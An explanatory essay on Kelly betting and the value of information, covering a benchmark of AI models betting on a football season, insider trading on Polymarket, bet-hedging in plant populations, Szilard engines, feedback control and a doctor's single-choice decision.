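After the loss on Burnley, the Claude Opus 4.6 run rebuilt its forecasts by mixing them with the bookmakers' odds, much as Benter had done, and recovered from a low of £135 to £219. In a GPT-5.4 run, the forecasts scored slightly worse than the odds on past matches, so the model bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. This was the correct response to having no edge. Runs that kept updating their forecasts and strategy lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never did. But the stronger models did most of the updating, so the comparison doesn't show how much updating helped.

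A model could have met the requirement to bet on every matchday by placing penny bets, losing at most £1.20 over the season, about half a percent of its bankroll. That would have beaten the average result of every model tested, so the requirement doesn't explain the losses.

Grady and colleagues also asked whether the models did as well as their data allowed. People with experience at betting funds wrote a list of good practices worth 52 points, such as staking a fraction of Kelly and allowing for promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5%, the highest of the five models, and the experienced person scored 73.1%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers or a different software framework didn't raise its returns. When it could read the list, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. This suggests that choosing a good method was a large part of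 the difficulty, although three runs are too few to measure the gain.

The person's 5.1% profit is weak evidence too, because it came from only 39 bets and the person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. The person tested about 260 possible factors on past seasons and kept fewer than ten, because many worked for a few seasons and then failed. The odds were the last ones before kick-off, which can reflect news about injuries and line-ups that neither the models nor the people had.

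The runs all used the same season, so a few surprising results could affect every one. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant. Grady and colleagues resampled Claude Opus 4.6's daily results to simulate other possible seasons, and the model made money in about a third of them.

The models may also have seen the season's results during training. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote the score of the match between Burnley and Manchester City in its reasoning, then decided to rely on its forecasting model. Under the instructions, a model could lose its bankroll if it didn't follow a rules-based strategy. Using remembered results would have raised returns, so memory can't explain the losses, but it would make a later model's profit hard to interpret. Testing on live matches would avoid this problem.

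Newer models have replaced all five since Grady and colleagues published the results in April 2026, so the figures describe the failures of those five and don't measure what current models can do.

### Insiders on prediction markets

Public football data may contain little information that isn't already in the closing odds. By contrast, some traders on prediction markets have an advantage because they know about an event before anyone else. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, but its traders use accounts called wallets, which need not show who owns them.

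*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new wallets that together earned about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the United States struck Iran by 28 February 2026. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. Another account bet $38,500 on contracts tied to the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and earned roughly $485,000. It placed its largest trades hours before the operation became public.

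These accounts may have had something much like Kelly's private wire. Suppose a trader has a tip that is 90% reliable and can pay 17 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the tip is right. The Kelly stake is 88% of the trader's wealth, and the expected gain is 1.86 bits, about 64 times what the 60% tipster adds in a game. The gain is smaller in practice, because few people will sell at 17 cents and buying raises the price. An official may also learn of only one operation, whereas Kelly's gambler gets a report before every game.

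In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about the Venezuelan operation to make about $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Trades that depend on the same operation tend to win or lose together, as do two blackjack hands at one table, so the 13 trades amounted to little more than one bet.

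To find out how common such trading is, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. For each wallet in each market, they combined five signals into a score:

- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profitability
- how close it came to the event
- how far the trader bet in one direction only

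The study flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would allow in the study's test, and made about $143 million in total. The average was about $680 per pair, so most of the flagged gains were much smaller than those in the famous cases.

The win rate means little without the prices paid, since contracts bought at 70 cents should win 70% of the time at fair odds. Profitability is also one of the five signals, so the screen is more likely to pick out winning bets, including lucky ones. Mitts and Ofir think $143 million is almost certainly too low, because the screen leaves out positions under $500, traders who sold, and insiders who kept their bets small to avoid notice. The screen could both include lucky bettors and miss insiders, and the total isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

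A flagged trader may not have inside information. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts gives the example of traders who built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election. Their forecasts were private information in Kelly's sense, but they came from analysis, as Benter's did. The growth rate depends only on how much information a signal adds beyond the odds, so a trading record alone can't show whether a trader used a good model or a stolen plan.

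A study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which Nechepurenko (2026) summarises in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tests whether each account's results could have come from choosing the direction of its trades at random. It covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. About 3% of the accounts produced most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The study identified 1,950 accounts, or roughly one in 900, as possible cases of trading on non-public information.

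Nechepurenko tried to detect insiders from prices. The method measures how much of a contract's move from its opening price to its final value happened before the public could know about the event. An early move towards the right answer would suggest a leak. Of 12,708 markets where insider trading seemed plausible, only 88 gave a usable score, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the event was shifted slightly. The method could score only one of 32 markets from documented insider cases.

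One difficulty is that the wording of some contracts, such as those on whether a "strike" will happen or a leader will be "out", often leaves no single moment when the answer becomes public. Another is that the price of a contract with a deadline tends to fall as time passes without the event. If the event then happens late, the price just before it may be below the opening price, which makes the score negative even if no one traded on a leak. Nechepurenko found that correcting for this decline raised the median score from −0.21 to −0.02 in one group of regulatory markets, but the median stayed at about −0.8 in another group.

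*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a campaign group, found that bets at long odds won 52% of the time in military markets, although such odds imply a chance well below half. The group's follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), examined 78,496 long-shot bets and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets.

The follow-up also warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and copy them within moments, armed forces and intelligence agencies can do the same. An insider who buys heavily before an operation reveals part of what they know to anyone watching the market, including the operation's targets.

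## Repeated decisions other than betting

Kelly's results depend on how money grows from round to round, so they also apply to some repeated decisions without a bookmaker. Consider a farmer who keeps the whole harvest as seed for the next year. One strain of wheat grows only in wet years and another only in dry ones, and the farmer has to divide the field between them each spring. The Kelly rule applies because of four conditions:

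- **Gains multiply.** Next year's crop is proportional to the seed from this year's. If the farmer sold every harvest and bought the same amount of seed each spring, profits would add up, and it would be best to sow only the strain with the higher expected profit.
- **The stake is divisible.** If the field had room for only one strain, the first wrong choice would leave no seed.
- **There are many rounds.** For a single harvest, the best division depends on how the farmer feels about risk.
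- **The signal comes before the choice.** A forecast that arrives after sowing helps only if it also predicts next year's weather.

The general ceiling then applies too, so the forecast can add no more to growth than its mutual information with the weather.

Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, use these conditions to model inequality. Each person in the model repeatedly sees a private signal, then divides their resources among bets on possible events at fair odds. Mistaken beliefs slow the growth of those resources, so the resources of people with equally good signals can grow at different rates. These differences shrink as people learn. The results come from mathematics and simulation. Real households can seldom bet on every event at fair odds, so the model doesn't show how much actual inequality comes from differences in information.

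### Populations in a changing environment

A population can meet the conditions without anyone making a decision. Its numbers multiply, and a lineage can spread its offspring over several types, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* uses the example of seeds that either germinate or stay dormant. If every seed germinates, one bad year can end the lineage.

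Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, model a population in which an individual's number of offspring depends on its type and on the environment. As with wealth, the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the factor by which the population multiplies. The lineage with the highest rate almost surely outgrows the others, so they use this rate as their measure of fitness.

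Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and the weather is independent from year to year. A plant of the right type for the year leaves three offspring, and one of the wrong type leaves none. Without a cue, the best lineage splits its offspring evenly between the two types, as a proportional bettor would. It multiplies by 1.5 every year, a growth rate of 0.585 bits per year. With perfect foresight it would triple every year, a growth rate of 1.585 bits per year. The difference of one bit per year equals the entropy of the weather.

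Suppose the temperature in early spring predicts the year's weather correctly 60% of the time, and all the plants respond to it. The best lineage makes 60% of its offspring the type suited to the predicted weather, and multiplies by 1.8 when the cue is right and 1.2 when it is wrong. Its growth rate is 0.614 bits, so the cue adds 0.029 bits, which equals its mutual information with the weather.

Rivoire and Leibler prove this equality under three assumptions: individuals inherit no information about past environments, they all perceive the same cue, and only the type that fits the environment survives. The table shows what happens in the example if either of the last two assumptions does not hold.

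| How often the cue is right | Gain from a shared cue if the wrong type dies (equal to the mutual information) | Gain from a shared cue if the wrong type leaves one offspring | Gain if each plant senses the cue separately and the wrong type dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.263 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.585 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.426 | 0.848 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.585 | 1.000 |

If the wrong type leaves one offspring, a lineage without a cue doubles every year. With the 60% cue, the best lineage makes 70% of its offspring the predicted type and still gains the full 0.029 bits. At 75% accuracy, it makes all of them the predicted type. With a more accurate cue, it would have to make more than 100% of them that type to gain the full mutual information, so it gains less, as does the investor who can't borrow.

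The last column shows that errors do less harm when individuals make them separately. If each plant senses the temperature for itself and 60% get it right each year, the population multiplies by 1.8 every year, instead of by 1.8 in some years and 1.2 in others. The gain is nine times the mutual information between the weather and one plant's signal. A bettor could do the same by giving every dollar its own 60% tipster whose mistakes were independent of the others'. The general ceiling still holds for the combined information in all the signals, because polling enough plants would reveal the weather, which is worth one bit.

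In *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) show that the average fitness gain from a signal that organisms sense individually is always greater than the signal's mutual information. They attribute the extra gain to selection favoring organisms that happened to get a better signal.

Inheritance can also serve as memory. Suppose each year has an 80% chance of being like the last. The survivors of a wet year are all of the wet type, so a lineage grows fastest if each offspring has an 80% chance of keeping its parent's type. This adds 0.278 bits to the growth rate, even though the plants sense nothing. If they also share a cue, the growth rate rises further by the cue's directed information, as it does for a bettor who gets tips on races that depend on one another.

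These results are theorems about a model, and populations differ from investors in important ways. An investor chooses a mix of assets, while natural selection produces a population's mix of types, and Rivoire and Leibler warn that this mix may not be the best one for the population. A population also consists of whole individuals, so it can die out through bad luck even if its expected growth rate is positive.

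In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) propose treating information and fitness as equivalent if fitness includes only growth beyond that of a population whose types are unrelated to the environment. In their model, more information means faster growth as long as the overall frequencies of types and environments stay the same.

Experiments have found bet-hedging in many organisms. Examples in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* include bacteria that survive antibiotics, the growth of flagella in bacteria, and rare cells that make some cancers resistant to drugs. These observations show that populations diversify, but not that a cue raises growth by its mutual information with the environment. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, suggests that researchers could adapt existing experimental systems to study this.

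### Engines driven by measurement

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an imaginary engine that turns information into work. A box at a constant temperature T contains a single gas molecule. The operator inserts a divider in the middle, measures which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule slowly push the divider to the other end. The operator then removes the divider and starts again. If the measurements are always right, each cycle yields kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

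If the measurement is sometimes wrong, moving the divider all the way is as reckless as betting everything on a noisy wire. When the molecule is on the other side, the operator has to squeeze it into a space that shrinks to nothing, which takes unlimited work. *Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction* (Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav, 2014) shows that the best position for the divider follows from proportional betting. The two problems correspond as follows.

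| Betting | Engine |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the race | Side of the box that holds the molecule |
| Tip | Measurement |
| Share of wealth staked on an outcome | That side's share of the box after the divider moves |
| Fair payout | One divided by that side's share at the start |
| Logarithm of wealth | Total work, in units of kT |

With a measurement that is right 60% of the time, the operator should move the divider until the measured side takes up 60% of the box. The cycle yields kT ln 1.2, or 0.182 kT, if the measurement is right, and loses 0.223 kT if it is wrong. The average yield is 0.020 kT, which is kT times the measurement's 0.029 bits of information converted to natural logarithms. Without a measurement, the second law of thermodynamics rules out a positive average, just as a bettor at fair odds can't expect a profit without a signal.

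Because the equations are the same, results about betting also apply to the engine. Suppose the divider can stop only in the middle or a quarter of the way from either end. With the 60% measurement, moving it to give the measured side 75% of the box would lose 0.034 kT on average, so the operator should leave it in the middle. If friction dissipates more than 0.020 kT per cycle, the operator should skip the cycle. Vinkler and colleagues also use Cover and Ordentlich's universal portfolio to run the engine when the measurement's accuracy is unknown.

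The mathematical match between betting and these engines is exact, but Vinkler and colleagues ignore the work needed to erase old measurements. For an engine with a finite memory, that work cancels the gain. They also report that experiments have demonstrated the physical limit on the work that measurement can yield. These experiments support the formula for engines but did not test bettors.

Work adds up from cycle to cycle, while wealth multiplies, so an operator who wants the most work on average and doesn't mind risk behaves like a Kelly bettor. A bettor who doesn't mind risk stakes everything. In *Adversarial Thermodynamics*, Arcos, Faist and colleagues (2025) work out the best strategy for more cautious operators. In their version, nobody measures anything. One player places the divider, a referee puts the molecule on one side or the other with known probabilities P, and a second player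 moves the divider. The second player's aversion to swings in the amount of work is r. The best final division follows the formula for the shares of a bettor with constant relative risk aversion c = 1 + r, with the starting division in place of the implied probabilities. The division equals P at r = 0, and the player moves the divider less as r grows.

Suppose the divider starts in the middle and the molecule has a 60% chance of being on the left. A player with r = 1 gives the left side 55% of the box instead of 60%. This lowers the average work from 0.020 kT to 0.015 kT, but it also lowers the work lost when the molecule is on the right from 0.223 kT to 0.106 kT. Arcos and colleagues find that this family of divisions is the most reliable way to reach a target amount of work over many cycles, just as the corresponding bets are for a bettor with a growth goal.

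The guaranteed amount of work such a player would accept instead is kT times a Rényi divergence. If the bettor counts growth instead of money, this corresponds to the guaranteed growth rate that Bleuler and colleagues found, although the paper says it has no analogue in gambling. The paper suggests using its formulas to design tiny engines with a chosen reliability, and notes that experiments with single electrons already come close to its setup.

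Gambling also has a counterpart to an equation that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Jarzynski's equation concerns the work done on a small system, and holds exactly however far a process drives the system from equilibrium. The second law follows from it. Hirono and Hidaka (2015), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, prove that for bets with two outcomes and no take, a bettor's wealth factor divided by the Kelly bettor's averages exactly 1, whatever the stake. With the 60% tipster, someone who stakes 40% gets 1.4/1.2 of the Kelly bettor's result after a win and 0.6/0.8 after a loss, and

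0.6 × 1.4/1.2 + 0.4 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

The limit on a bettor's growth rate follows from this equality, much as the second law of thermodynamics follows from Jarzynski's equality. Robert Bell and Cover had already derived the bettor's equality for investing when rounds are independent. Hirono and Hidaka extend it to games whose rounds can depend on earlier results.

### Feedback control

A thermostat repeatedly observes a room and acts on it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, judge a controller by how much it reduces the entropy of the system's state. They prove that

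reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + I(X;C),

where X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. Each bit that the controller observes can remove at most one further bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. If it observes the switch perfectly, it can always turn the switch off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If it acts on a reading that is right 60% of the time, the switch ends up off 60% of the time. The switch's entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, and this reduction of 0.029 bits equals the mutual information between the reading and the switch.

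The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole with constant total entropy. Any entropy that leaves the system must go elsewhere, except for the part the controller can cancel by using what it knows about the system. Observation may also give no advantage. A controller with a reset button that turned the switch off from either position could remove the whole bit of entropy without looking.

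The "largest reduction without observation" is the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not only the actual one. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions. One action moves positions 1 and 2 to position 1 and leaves the others alone. A second action moves 3 and 4 to position 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Either action alone reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows whether the dial is in the first two positions or the last two can always bring it to position 1. This removes all 2 bits, 1.5 more than without observation, using one bit of information. The theorem still holds because the first action removes a full bit when the dial is equally likely to be at 1 or 2, so the limit with one bit of information is 2 bits.

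Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of information because small uncertainties about its state keep growing. If the uncertainty doubles at every step under every available action, the controller must observe at least one bit per step to stop it growing. Touchette and Lloyd apply this limit to the logistic map, a simple equation whose values can fluctuate chaotically. They compare the limit with a known method that steers the system by making small changes to the equation. Their evidence for this case is a calculation and numerical simulations.

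The connection with betting is an analogy. A controller has no wealth to reinvest, and low entropy isn't the same as success. A heating system that always keeps a room at 35°C leaves little uncertainty about the temperature, but the room is too hot. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than the ability to limit entropy, which they call a prerequisite.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the theorem in terms of "blind" and "sighted" policies. Its title refers to using the theorem in reverse. If a policy removes n more bits than any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution, it must share at least n bits of information with its environment.

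### A single choice that can't be divided

A doctor has to give a patient one of two drugs. There is a 70% chance that the patient has illness A and a 30% chance that it is illness B. Each drug cures only one of the illnesses, half a dose of each cures neither, and there is no time for a second attempt. The doctor can see a test result before choosing, but the other three conditions are not met.

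Without a test, the doctor gives the drug for A, which cures the patient 70% of the time. Suppose a test is right 60% of the time for either illness. If it indicates B, the chance of A falls only from 70% to 61%, so the doctor still gives the drug for A. The test provides 0.024 bits of information about the illness but doesn't raise the cure rate.

| Test | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of a cure | Gain (percentage points) |
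|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0.024 | 70% | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.100 | 70% | 0 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.160 | 75% | 5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.456 | 90% | 20 |
| Detects one in ten cases of B, with no false alarms | 0.054 | 73% | 3 |

The last test carries about half as much information as the one that is right 70% of the time, but only the last test ever improves the doctor's choice.

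A plant lineage facing the same chances would gain from a cue that is right 60% of the time. If 70% of years were wet and only the type suited to the year survived, the best lineage would make 78% of its offspring the wet type after a wet cue and 61% after a dry one. These small shifts from 70% would add the cue's full 0.024 bits to the lineage's growth rate. The doctor can't make a small shift with one patient. Even with 1,000 similar patients, the doctor should give them all the drug for A, because cures add up instead of multiplying.

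*The fitness value of information* (2005) notes that behavioural biologists usually measure information by its worth to a decision maker, while neurobiologists usually use Shannon's measures. It shows that the two kinds of measure are closely related when a population evolves in an uncertain environment. For the doctor, the worth of a test is the chance of a cure with it minus the chance without it. This difference depends on the patient as well as the test. If both illnesses were equally likely, the doctor would cure 70% of patients using the test that is right 70% of the time, but only 55% using the one that detects a tenth of B cases. Neither test is a degraded copy of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them.
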